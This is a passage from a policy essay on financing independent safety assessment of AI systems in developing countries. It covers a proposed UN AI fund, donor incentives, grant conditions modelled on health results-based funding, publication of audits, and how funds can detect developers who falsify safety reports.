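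Safety assessment could be added under the fund's existing plan, whose categories of data and skills could easily include test questions in local languages and nurses to grade the answers. One per cent of $1 billion is $10 million, enough for several hundred budgets like the chatbot's. Donors could earmark that amount, or the fund could reserve it from unrestricted money, leaving the assessors free to decide what to test.

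### From a recommendation to a $3 billion target

The proposal goes back to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres appointed. In September 2024 it recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" and found that no existing fund had the size and mandate to do so. That month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that took the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks one of the compact's commitments. The UN marked this task as completed when he submitted his report in 2025, although nobody had yet agreed to contribute.

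In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, New Delhi). He said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

By July he was about to send recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president at the time, told reporters that the fund would not exist before September but would be set up by the next Dialogue. She could not yet give a figure, and added that "money is hardly the challenge", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the fund had become part of UN80, a wider reform of the organisation. The next Dialogue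 is on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

Through September 2026, the fund appears not to have launched, and no payment appears to have been made. The abstract of the July meeting's official summary, on the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, calls for sustained investment but does not mention a fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to find the donors.

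The United States could contribute a great deal but seems unlikely to. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States could support a fund for skills and computers without contradicting this position, since such a fund need not involve governance. It would find a UN fund that set standards for assessing AI systems much harder to accept.

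### What the technology companies would have to contribute

The proposed donation of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent sounds trivial, but the amount it raises depends on the value of the transactions it applies to. Dividing the target by the rate gives the value required:

| Money needed each year | Transactions needed at 0.01% | Transactions needed at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million (more than 1,000 chatbot budgets) | $300 billion | $60 billion |
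| $1 billion | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $3 billion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

The United Nations report does not define "relevant" transactions. If the term means a company's own sales, a company with $400 billion in annual revenue would give $40 million a year at the lower rate and $200 million at the higher. Raising $1 billion a year would take 25 companies of that size at the lower rate, or five at the higher. Very few companies are that large, so on this definition the idea works only if nearly all the biggest ones join and pay close to the higher rate.

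Counting every payment that passes through a platform would make the base much larger, but it would change who bears the cost. An online marketplace that keeps 3 per cent of each sale earns $3 when a customer spends $100. A donation of 0.05 per cent of the $100 is five cents, which is 1.7 per cent of the marketplace's revenue and a larger share of its profit. The marketplace's shareholders would probably notice a donation of that size, although Guterres expects the donations to be "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders".

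Paying for safety assessment alone is far more realistic. One company with $400 billion in sales could fund more than 1,000 chatbot budgets a year at the lowest proposed rate. But it would have to give voluntarily while its competitors kept their money, a problem all voluntary donors face.

### Why donors give less than they should

Suppose ten donors are deciding whether to pay for test questions in languages spoken in several countries. Each donor can use the questions because its own aid projects or companies operate there. Every dollar given brings each donor 30 cents of benefit, or $3 across all ten.

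If only one donor gives a dollar, it gets back 30 cents and loses 70, although the group as a whole gains. If all ten give a dollar, each receives $3 and is $2 better off. But any one of them could do better still by keeping its dollar, because it would receive $2.70 from the other nine donations.

| Donors that give $1 | Result for each donor that gives | Result for each donor that does not |
|---|---|---|
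| 1 | Loses $0.70 | Gains $0.30 |
| 3 | Loses $0.10 | Gains $0.90 |
| 4 | Gains $0.20 | Gains $1.20 |
| 10 | Gains $2.00 | – |

Each extra dollar costs the donor a net 70 cents, whatever the others do. Donors who care only about their own benefit therefore give nothing, and all ten miss a gain of $2.

A conditional pledge can change this. Suppose each donor can sign a pledge that becomes binding only if at least four donors sign. If fewer sign, nobody pays, so signing is safe. A donor that expects exactly three others to sign has a good reason to sign too, because its signature raises its gain from zero to 20 cents.

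The arrangement can still fail. A donor that expects only one or two others to sign may not bother, because its signature would make no difference. All ten could reason this way and produce nothing. A donor that expects four others to sign does better by staying out and collecting $1.20. The most stable successful result is therefore for exactly four donors to sign and gain 20 cents each, while the other six gain $1.20 each. Every donor would prefer to be one of the six, so all of them might wait for others to sign first.

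A higher threshold reduces free-riding but makes failure more likely. If all ten had to sign, each donor's signature would be decisive and nobody could benefit by staying out. But then a change of government in one country could cancel the project. The pledges also have to be binding. If four donors sign and one fails to pay, the other three lose 10 cents each, and a donor that foresees this may refuse to sign.

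Matching can make giving worthwhile for a donor even if no other donor gives. If a foundation adds $3 to every dollar, a donor's dollar puts $4 into the fund and brings the donor $1.20 in benefits. Any match above about $2.33 per dollar would be enough. However, the foundation must be willing to provide most of the money and to withhold it if others give nothing. If everyone knows that it would pay anyway, the match has no effect.

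Real donors are less predictable than the ones in this example. Governments also give to gain influence or to please voters, and a single donor with enough at stake may pay for everything. A company that sells a base model in Kenya might gain more than a dollar from each dollar spent on testing it in Kiswahili, since the tests would help it sell the model. It would then have a reason to fund those tests and neglect any that didn't help its sales.

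### Do donors pay what they promise?

Even legal obligations do not guarantee payment. Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* that Guterres warned UN members in January 2026 that the organisation risked "imminent financial collapse", partly because unpaid contributions had reached a record level. They also report that early figures indicate the largest annual fall in official development aid on record. These figures make Baerbock's remark about money look optimistic. A pooled AI fund would normally be separate from the UN's regular budget, but it would ask many of the same finance ministries for money.

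The International Atomic Energy Agency funds much of its help for poorer countries through contributions that fall between assessed and purely voluntary. Its members owe a share of the regular budget, which pays for most of its inspections, but this help comes from a separate Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree on an annual target for the fund, and each receives a suggested share based on the UN's scale of assessments. Payment is voluntary, but the agency reports how much of the target it has received, so governments can see who has fallen short.

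An AI fund could easily copy this scale for government donors. Companies and foundations have no agreed scale, though one could be based on their revenue or spending on AI. The percentage of a funding target that donors pay can also be misleading, because members who help choose the target can keep it low. A fund that receives all of a small target may still have much too little money for the work.

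Unitaid, a global health agency, has a better record. According to the United Nations report, the agency's charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. This gives a useful idea of how much a small levy can raise, but it is poor evidence of whether technology companies would donate, because passengers in participating countries have to pay the charge to fly. Guterres describes his version as a donation instead of a tax, so it would lack the compulsion that made the airline charge dependable. It would also need to raise more than seven times as much each year to reach $1 billion.

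The vaccine bonds that support Gavi, the vaccine alliance, are backed by donor countries' legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank manages the sale of the bonds, Gavi receives the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. Defaulting would damage a donor's reputation with investors as well as with a health charity, which probably makes donors more likely to pay. But Guterres does not compare promised and actual payments for either Unitaid or the bonds, and the amount raised is not enough to calculate how reliably each donor paid.

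The successful schemes thus relied on a tax or a binding contract. An AI fund with neither should promise grantees only money it has already received, and should hold a reserve. If a donor paid six months late, keeping the regional team together would cost 66,000 euros, much less than recruiting and training new assessors.

Longer grants would also help. The white paper *From Access to Agency*, which the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman helped to write, points out that institutions take a decade to build while most grants last one to three years, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). An institution funded by one-year grants needs nine renewals to last ten years. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance, the institution has a 39 per cent chance of getting all nine. With three-year grants it needs only three renewals, and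 its chance rises to 73 per cent.

### Who is paying now

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's estimate of $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development covers every use of AI. They found few safety assessments, so only a small part of the money can have gone to that work. The estimate is also probably out of date, because in September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion over two years, an average of $500 million a year from one donor.

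The largest announcements mostly concern general uses of AI:

| Programme | Sum announced | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion over two years | Commitment, September 2026 | Education, health, farming and language data |
| Gates Foundation and Anthropic | $200 million, partly in kind | Partnership, May 2026 | Health, education and economic programmes |
| Current AI | $400 million | Initial commitments, 2025 | Public-interest AI |
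| Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) | Varies by phase | Already funding projects | AI research and capacity |
| African Union's AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in 2025 | Infrastructure, talent and businesses |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Commitment at launch | Safety research worldwide |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | Not yet set up | Skills, data and computing power |

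Adding up the second column would be a mistake because the two Gates entries may overlap, the sums cover different periods, and the total would count a target as income. In 2025, Guterres made the same complaint about AI funding in general, noting that several announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money. He also calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states in other regions.

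The Gates Foundation's $1 billion commitment shows that a large contribution may set aside nothing specifically for safety assessment. *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays an Associated Press report, lists about $400 million for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for farming and $100 million for data in languages that AI systems handle badly. The language data could still help assessors, especially if the foundation keeps some of it out of public training sets so that models cannot learn the answers to future tests. The health projects will presumably include some tests, but the developers would run them unless the foundation hires someone independent.

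Programmes such as AI4D, which the Canadian and British governments support, already pay for work in lower-resource countries. Current AI, a partnership launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, supports open data and tools that assessors could use. Neither AI4D nor Current AI exists mainly to test deployed systems.

The AI Safety Fund is the only entry in the table devoted to safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, created it with philanthropic partners, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. It supports independent researchers anywhere in the world but does not reserve money for lower-resource countries. Its initial $10 million is 1 per cent of what the Gates Foundation has committed.

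Development agencies have paid for some of the few independent assessments. Germany's GIZ paid for the thirteen described earlier, and the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. In 2020 the bank also had Eticas screen a group of AI systems being considered for expansion funding during the pandemic, and it later adopted the screening as a permanent internal tool. Evaluation can therefore become a routine part of a lender's work without any new fund. These cases are better evidence than any announcement because the assessments were carried out.

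Newer programmes could add more money. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries. Most of the 10 billion has still to be raised. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that a UN-backed network for sharing AI skills began work in Geneva in July. The network could connect assessors with universities abroad, but it would not pay the assessors' salaries.

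China has proposed and launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writers come largely from Chinese institutions, presents it as a Chinese contribution to global governance. It began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Signing commits a country to cooperate but gives little indication of how much assessment work anyone will fund.

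### What donors may want in return

Donors can influence an assessment without changing its results, for example by choosing the country, the language, the type of system or the method. In the GIZ assessments, Galdon Clavell and Magaard adapted their method to the agency's programme and carried out a lighter assessment than their full audit. That was a reasonable use of a limited budget, and every assessment produced recommendations for improving the system. But a fund that wanted to know whether the systems were safe for patients or farmers might have needed the full audit.

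Companies have a more direct interest in the results, because assessors may find faults in their models. As with research credits, a company can influence the fund without threatening anyone if the fund's staff depend on its next payment.

One response is to pool the money so that no assessor deals with a particular donor. In Guterres's design, donors would sit on a steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would examine proposals, a wider advisory group would limit commercial influence, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. This would make favouritism easier to detect, but a large donor could still leave the fund, which is its strongest means of pressure.

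A limit on each donor's share would reduce that pressure, but it could cost the fund a lot of money. Suppose one donor offers $8 million and four others offer $500,000 each. If no donor may provide more than a fifth of the total, the large donor can give only $500,000, and the fund shrinks from $10 million to $2.5 million. A limit makes sense once a fund has many donors, but before then it mostly reduces the money available.

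Some donors would reply that they are entitled to a say. Governments have to explain to taxpayers what their aid achieved, and a foundation with expertise in health can probably choose health projects better than a general committee. Donors may also want more openness than recipients do. A ministry that has bought a faulty system has a strong reason to keep the audit private, and a donor that insists on publication could protect the people the system affects.

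These arguments support letting donors choose broad subjects and countries, but not letting them choose the assessor, edit the findings or delay publication. The contribution agreement should rule out all three before any work begins. The fund could also ask company donors for several years' money in advance. Five years of the three-person regional team would cost 660,000 euros. A company that had paid the whole amount at the start could still complain about a critical report, but it could not respond by cutting the team's salaries.

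## Conditions attached to the money

Even after donors have paid into a fund, the fund can set disbursement conditions, which are things a grantee must do or show before it receives the next instalment. Grantees work to meet these conditions, so a badly chosen one can use up a safety budget without making the system any safer.

### Four things a fund can ask for

A fund can require an activity, a document, a measured result or the publication of findings. The start-up with the health chatbot could satisfy any of these and leave patients at the same risk:

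| Condition | What the start-up must do | How it could comply without making the chatbot safer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Have nurses ask the chatbot 300 questions in each language | Run the tests and fix nothing |
| Document | Submit a safety plan | Hire a consultant to write a plan that the developers never read |
| Measured result | Cut dangerous answers in the second language from 12 per cent to 3 per cent | Train the chatbot on the test questions, or make it answer everything with "see a doctor" |
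| Publication | Put the assessor's findings online | Agree to such a narrow assessment that there is little to find |

Combining conditions closes some of these loopholes. The fund could pay for the tests once the nurses finish grading, and hold back further payment until the start-up has fixed the faults and passed a second test with new questions. It could also require the chatbot to give useful answers to most ordinary questions, so that it can't pass by refusing to help.

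Measured results come closest to what patients need, but they depend partly on luck. Suppose the fund pays only if the chatbot gives no more than nine dangerous answers to 300 questions, or 3 per cent. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 3 per cent would fail about 41 per cent of the time, depending on which questions the nurses happened to ask, and one with a true rate of 4 per cent would pass about a quarter of the time. An all-or-nothing payment based on one such test would also give the start-up a strong reason to dispute every grade.

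### Performance-based funding at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was one of the first large health funders to tie money to results, a method called performance-based funding. Until 2013, its grants usually had two phases, and funding for the second was supposed to depend on results in the first. Staff calculated the percentage of each target that the grantee had reached and converted the average into a grade from A1 down to C. Each grade corresponded to a range of funding, but staff could change the grade because of management problems or choose a sum outside the range.

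*Grant Performance and Payments at the Global Fund* (Fan, Duran and colleagues, 2013) analysed 508 grants from 2002 to 2011. HIV and malaria grants with better grades were more likely to continue into the second phase, but better grades were not associated with larger payments. The most consistent predictor of a grant's second-phase funding was the amount it received in the first. In a sample of grants to the largest recipients, staff set at least 42 per cent of the second-phase amounts outside the range for the grant's grade. One Ethiopian HIV grant reached 76 per cent of its treatment target and 120 per cent of its targets for distributing condoms and for testing patients for sexually transmitted infections, though it lagged on at least one other measure. It received the second-lowest grade and 17 per cent of the money originally planned for its second phase.

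Staff may have had good reasons for these decisions, but a grantee that can't predict how much it will be paid for better results has little financial incentive to pursue them. An AI fund should therefore put the payment formula in the grant agreement.

The Global Fund now bases each country's allocation mainly on its disease burden and economic capacity, according to the fund's *Sources of Funding* page. The fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) puts total country allocations for 2026 to 2028 at $10.783 billion. At least 15 per cent of grant funding depends on countries meeting requirements to contribute their own money, according to the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight (2026).

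Grantees can also propose to receive money for verified results instead of accounting for what they spend. The Global Fund's *Payment for Results* (2024) gives the example of a country that earns $1,000 for each person whose treatment has suppressed HIV. If the country reaches its target of 5,000 people, it earns $5 million. If it has already received $500,000 in advance, the final payment is $4.5 million. Payments are normally proportional, so a country that reached 4,000 people would still earn $4 million.

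A similar formula for the chatbot could pay 100 euros for each dangerous answer removed. If repairs cut the number from 36 to 18 out of 300, the start-up would earn 1,800 euros, whereas an all-or-nothing target of nine would pay nothing. But a start-up that knew the formula could leave obvious faults in place until after the first test and then be paid to fix them. Basing payment on how close the chatbot comes to a fixed standard would remove that incentive.

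The Global Fund advises caution where a grantee has weak data systems or cannot pay for the work before the money arrives. Both could easily be true of a small start-up. An advance solves the second problem but weakens the incentive, because a grantee that already has 60 per cent of the money has less to gain from good results than one with 20 per cent. For the chatbot, the fund should probably pay for all the testing in advance and make only a small final payment depend on results.

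### Bonuses compared with plain budgets

Health researchers have tested results-based payment more thoroughly than anyone is likely to test it in AI for years. *Financial Incentives to Increase Utilization of Reproductive, Maternal, and Child Health Services* (Neelsen, de Walque and colleagues, 2021) combines 58 papers and reports on 52 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. About 55 per cent of the studies were randomised, and the rest used other methods to estimate what would have happened without the programme. Some programmes paid clinics and health workers for results, while others gave patients vouchers or paid households that used the services.

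| Service | Average gain when providers were paid for results (percentage points) | Average gain across all types of programme (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern contraception | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Four or more antenatal checks | Close to 0 | 1.4 |
| Tetanus vaccination in pregnancy | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Birth in a health facility | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Postnatal check | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Full childhood vaccination | 3.9 | 4.4 |

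A gain of 4.4 percentage points means that, out of every 1,000 births, 44 more took place in a health facility. In the provider column, the figures for tetanus vaccination and postnatal checks could be due to chance.

Most of these studies compared clinics that received both extra money and a condition with clinics that received neither. In six programmes, however, the comparison group received the same amount of money without the condition. For four of the six services, the estimated effect was more than two percentage points smaller in those programmes, which is a large difference given how low the averages are. Only one of the six differences passed the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, so this evidence is tentative.

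*Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 59 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Paying for performance may slightly improve most health outcomes compared with ordinary care, but the review found little or no effect compared with alternatives such as extra funding. These schemes probably improve the quality of care, especially the aspects they reward directly.

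De Walque and Kandpal (2022), in *Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage*, report pooled data from five African projects that compared performance pay with budgets that clinics could spend as they chose. Performance pay added little except for births in health facilities. The reviews overlap in the programmes they cover, so they are not three independent confirmations. But the World Bank had put more than $2.5 billion into such schemes, and its researchers had no obvious reason to find against them.

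Some results are better. *Performance-based financing for improving HIV/AIDS service delivery*, a systematic review, found that adults under such schemes were 74 per cent more likely to receive antiretroviral drugs, but individual HIV testing did not increase. The review included only four studies. In Tanzania, *Does dosage matter?* compared eight districts that had results-based payments on top of direct funding with six that had only direct funding. The payments improved 14 of the 24 outcomes they rewarded, but they also brought extra resources, so the study cannot separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the extra money.

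De Walque and Kandpal offer a convincing explanation for the weak effects. In antenatal care in five African countries, less than a third of the shortfall from international standards was care that workers had the knowledge and equipment to provide but did not. The rest came from missing equipment or knowledge, which a bonus for the worker does not supply. An AI fund could ask whether the start-up already has the means to fix each fault in its chatbot. If the start-up knows that the chatbot confuses two medicines and has not fixed it, a condition may help. If nobody on the team speaks the second language well enough to notice, the start-up needs money for a nurse who does.

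The comparison with health has limits. A clinic provides the same service thousands of times and can earn a little more for each extra patient, whereas a start-up releases one chatbot. These studies also did not test the most important condition for AI, which is letting an outsider examine the system. LSE's *Improving effective health coverage* (2022), by World Bank researchers, says the useful question about performance pay is how and in what sequence to use it. For a safety fund, the sensible order is to pay for testing capacity first and attach conditions to repairs afterwards.

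### Five clauses for a grant agreement

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to adopt five commitments, which they say would work equally well in grants, loans, procurement contracts and national budgets:

- Make independent evaluation a condition of funding, in proportion to the system's power over people. Continue it from design through deployment, and pay for it out of the deployment budget.
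- Evaluate what happens to people, with help from communities and local experts, and not only how the model performs.
- Add AI risk to the checks that funders already make on grantees and suppliers, and to their existing evaluations of programmes.
- Secure publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress.
- Spend on open test sets and tools that work with any company's model.

They add that people in the regions where the systems operate must be able to evaluate them. Otherwise, the clauses would mostly bring in more foreign consultants.

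A fund could make a tranche conditional on meeting the evaluation and publication clauses, because a grantee either meets them or does not. The clause on effects determines what the evaluator looks at. For the chatbot, a clinic could call 100 users a month later to ask what they did with the advice. The other two clauses mainly bind the funder.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard claim that no major funder yet requires independent evaluation, and they apply this to several recent programmes, including Current AI and Humanity AI. Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. They also cite Galdon Clavell's earlier analysis of EU research funding, in which less than a third of AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, ethics or responsibility.

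Some funders already use parts of the idea. The Inter-American Development Bank has internal screening, and the Lacuna Fund has rules on openness. When the Global Fund pays for health results, it names a verifier in the grant agreement and can reject one that lacks independence. None of these is a binding requirement for outside evaluation of a deployed AI system, so they do not disprove the claim. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the claim only to the best of their knowledge, and a single grant agreement with such a requirement would disprove it. Settling the matter would require reading the current terms of the dozen or so main funders.

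### One audit published, one withheld

Two of Eticas's audits show why the publication clause has to come first. The first was of Robot Laura, a system that had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021. It predicts deaths from a patient's last five sets of vital signs. Its developers made it predict far more deaths than occur so that it would miss fewer. In the hospital records that Eticas examined, it predicted death for 31.2 per cent of men, of whom 17.4 per cent died, and for 26.2 per cent of women, of whom 12.3 per cent died.

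Even with the extra caution, the system missed women aged 18 to 39 at 1.43 times the comparison rate, above the auditors' upper limit of 1.25. Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about this disparity, adjusting the model and testing it again. The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit in 2021, so any hospital using the system can read the finding.

The second audit examined the child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources. Eticas tested five possible stand-ins for harm to a child and found that the model used separation from the family because that was the easiest to predict, although many children suffer severe harm without entering a separation programme. The model was not trained on children aged 16 or 17 or those without information about their parents, yet it scored both groups every month. A child with a relative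 who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher risk predictions than others.

Six years later, the audit is still unpublished. Confidentiality obligations prevent Galdon Clavell and Magaard from naming the country, and they assume the model is still scoring children.

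Two cases cannot show that publication makes systems safer. One system belonged to a company and the other to a ministry, which had more to lose politically. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the published audit informed the company and a regional policy programme, but they do not report whether anyone adjusted the model or whether fewer women went unnoticed. The cases do show how much depends on the commissioning body when the contract does not say whether the audit will be published. A fund could require publication within, say, 90 days of delivery, which would give the developer time to fix any fault that an attacker could exploit. Nobody should be able to extend the deadline, and the public version should leave out patients' and children's records.

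### Thirteen assessments with no reward

The thirteen GIZ assessments tested how developers respond when a funder invites scrutiny but attaches few consequences to the outcome. Besides the coffee, farming-advice and landslide systems described earlier, they covered a chatbot for government services in Kenya, a tool for detecting cashew disease in Ghana, and one that classified Indian forests by the carbon they store. The assessors looked at bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse.

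The developers received a free outside review and specific advice. In Rwanda, the assessors recommended adding population and construction data to the landslide system so that its maps would show where people now live. For a crop-mapping system in Telangana, India, they recommended improving the model's performance on poor field photographs and explaining how the mapmakers chose their samples. For the farming-advice platform, they asked who would be responsible for a wrong answer when different organisations supplied the data, the model and the service.

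Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the assessments raised awareness of risk and helped teams take action, but they do not count how many recommendations the teams carried out. Following the advice also did not give a team better access to funding. A safety fund could change that cheaply by holding back the 2,000 euros that the chatbot's budget sets aside for fixes until the start-up and the assessor agree on a list of repairs. It could then release the money as the start-up completes them. A team that finished the list could also be considered first for its next grant.

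Conditions might turn this goodwill into box-ticking. The evidence from health is mildly reassuring. De Walque and Kandpal report pooled data from six countries in which performance pay had no significant effect on health workers' motivation or satisfaction. But those workers received extra pay, and a developer waiting for money it already expected might react differently.

### When gatekeepers insist

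Medical journals provide an example of an effective condition. Registering a clinical trial means recording in advance what it will measure, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that registrations at the main American registry tripled within two years after journal editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005. They also cite Kaplan and Irvin (2015), who found that the share of large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials reporting positive results fell from 57 per cent before mandatory registration to 8 per cent after it.

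The rise in registrations was large and quick, which is good evidence that researchers complied. The fall in positive results is harder to interpret, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the possible causes. If registration alone explained the fall, about six in seven of the earlier positive results would have come from loose reporting. But later trials may also have tested less promising treatments, or compared them with better ordinary care.

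A fund could copy this condition almost exactly. The start-up would file its safety plan, including the types of question and the result that would stop the release, before the nurses began testing, so it could not lower the pass mark after seeing the answers. But journals had more leverage than a small fund has, because researchers need publications for their careers and the leading journals acted together. Registration is also much cheaper than an outside assessment, which makes up half the chatbot's budget.

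Rules on public access to research more closely resemble a disbursement condition. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that compliance with these rules passed 80 per cent once funders linked enforcement to grant payments, but they cite no study for the figure. Making a finished paper available is also easier than repairing a faulty system.

The Equator Principles, the banks' rules on environmental and social studies, are weaker evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit them with creating the new profession of assessors and giving communities ways to seek redress, again without citing a study. Even if they are right, this shows that borrowers paid for assessments, not that they built less harmful dams or mines. Showing a reduction in harm would require comparing projects under the principles with similar projects financed by other banks. The borrower also conducts the assessment, which creates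 the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

### Whose priorities?

Conditions let foreign donors decide which risks a country should prioritize. A donor might insist on tests for bioweapons risks when the health ministry cares more about AI systems recommending wrong doses for children. The Global Fund reduces this problem by asking countries that base their applications on a national health plan to take their indicators from that plan. An AI fund could require that an independent assessment be done and published, but let local nurses, patients and officials choose which harms it covers.

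Local control does not resolve disagreements within a country. The ministry in the child-welfare case might have described a publication clause as foreign interference, while the families it scored might have welcomed one. A fund should therefore be flexible about the content of an assessment but require publication, because publication protects people who have no say in the grant agreement.

### Small developers and scaled conditions

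Each extra condition takes staff time, and a start-up with five employees has little to spare. The fund should pay for whatever it requires, including the hours spent gathering documents for the assessor. It should also set few conditions. The Global Fund suggests one to five payment indicators for each objective, and one or two would be enough for a chatbot.

Scaling conditions to a system's power over people would spare most small developers the full burden. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not define this power in detail, but a fund could ask how serious a mistake would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they could refuse or appeal. A scale might begin like this:

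| System | Power over people | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Farming-advice tool | Farmers can ignore it, though bad advice could cost them a harvest | The developer tests it and publishes the questions and results |
| Health chatbot | Users can ignore it, but a wrong dose could kill | An outsider assesses it before release and after each change of base model |
| Child-welfare scoring | Families cannot opt out | An independent auditor examines it before use, with access to records of what happened to the children, and publishes the findings |

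The outside assessment of the chatbot would cost about 3,000 euros, including the native-speaking testers, if a local assessor did it at the wages assumed earlier. The child-welfare audit would cost far more, but a government that can score 3.9 million children every month can presumably afford it.

Withholding money can also hurt the people the condition is meant to protect. If the start-up misses its target and loses the whole tranche, it may stop monitoring a chatbot that patients are still using. The fund could keep paying the 2,400 euros a year for monitoring and withhold the rest. It should also make the start-up agree in advance to suspend the service if the chatbot has a dangerous fault.

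### Easier money elsewhere

Developers can also turn to less demanding funders. Suppose the fund offers the start-up 20,000 euros, but meeting its conditions takes 3,000 euros' worth of unpaid staff time. An investor who offers 18,000 euros on otherwise equal terms and requires no tests is then the better choice by 1,000 euros. If the fund pays for the staff time, its offer is better by 2,000 euros. A start-up that expects to lose customers over a bad report may still choose the investor, so the developers who expect the worst results are the most likely to go elsewhere.

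If funders set common terms, recipients would find it harder to avoid conditions by switching funders. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development, few enough to agree on a standard clause. However, companies offering free model credits and private investors would have no obligation to adopt it.

Procurement rules could cover developers that funders' conditions don't reach. If a health ministry refuses to buy any chatbot without a published independent assessment, a start-up that wants to sell to it needs an assessment whether its money came from a foundation, an investor or its own sales. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect such rules to survive changes of government better than separate AI laws. The ministry would still have to apply the rule to systems it built itself.

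## What a fund cannot do without verification powers

A start-up can spend its grant as agreed and still publish a false safety report. Receipts only show where the money went, so a fund needs verification powers to detect the false report. These powers give it the right to check a claim independently, through inspection, access to systems or records, or repeated tests, whether or not the developer agrees at the time.

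### Clean accounts and a false report

Suppose a fund gives the health chatbot start-up 2,500 euros to pay the nurses. The nurses write the 600 questions, grade the answers and sign for their wages. They mark 12 per cent of the answers in the second language as dangerous, but the start-up reports 3 per cent.

The fund's accountant compares the wage sheets with the bank statements and finds no discrepancy, because the start-up paid for the tests and lied only about the results. The accountant would find more fault with an honest start-up that had lost half its receipts.

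To find out whether the 3 per cent figure is correct, somebody has to read the nurses' original grades or ask the chatbot the questions again. Even then, the fund may have no way to penalise the start-up or take the chatbot offline. Checking spending, checking safety claims and imposing consequences are separate powers, and a fund can have one without the others.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer can save $50,000 by inventing results instead of running a real assessment. The fund still owes the developer $100,000 for work already done and will withhold that money if it discovers the fraud. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected loss is only $30,000, so cheating pays. It stops paying when the chance reaches 50 per cent, because the expected loss then equals the saving.

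Once the developer has received the last tranche, the fund has nothing left to withhold. The developer may still care about later grants, or about hospitals that would stop buying its product. Let *S* be what the sham saves, *T* the unpaid tranche, *F* the future profit the developer would lose if caught, and *q* the probability of detection. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

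*q* × (*T* + *F*) ≥ *S*, or *q* ≥ *S* ÷ (*T* + *F*)

| Stage of the grant | Unpaid tranche | Future profit at risk | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last tranche | $100,000 | None | 50% |
| Before the last tranche | $100,000 | $150,000 | 20% |
| After the last tranche | None | $150,000 | 33% |
| After the last tranche | None | $40,000 | No rate is high enough |

*F* includes only profit, so a further grant of $200,000 that pays for $190,000 of work is worth only $10,000 to the developer. Likewise, if the $100,000 tranche were an advance for new work costing $70,000, losing it would cost the developer $30,000, which is less than the sham saves.

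The formula also assumes that the fund never accuses an honest developer and always acts on what it finds. Let *r* be the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest assessment, and *a* the chance that it acts on a finding. The condition becomes:

*a* × (*q* − *r*) × (*T* + *F*) ≥ *S*

Suppose a fund catches 60 per cent of sham assessments but also wrongly condemns 15 per cent of honest ones. Its effective detection rate is the difference, 45 per cent, which is too low for a $100,000 tranche to deter cheating. If the fund then acts on only half its findings, perhaps because a donor or minister intervenes, the developer must have at least $222,000 at stake to be deterred.

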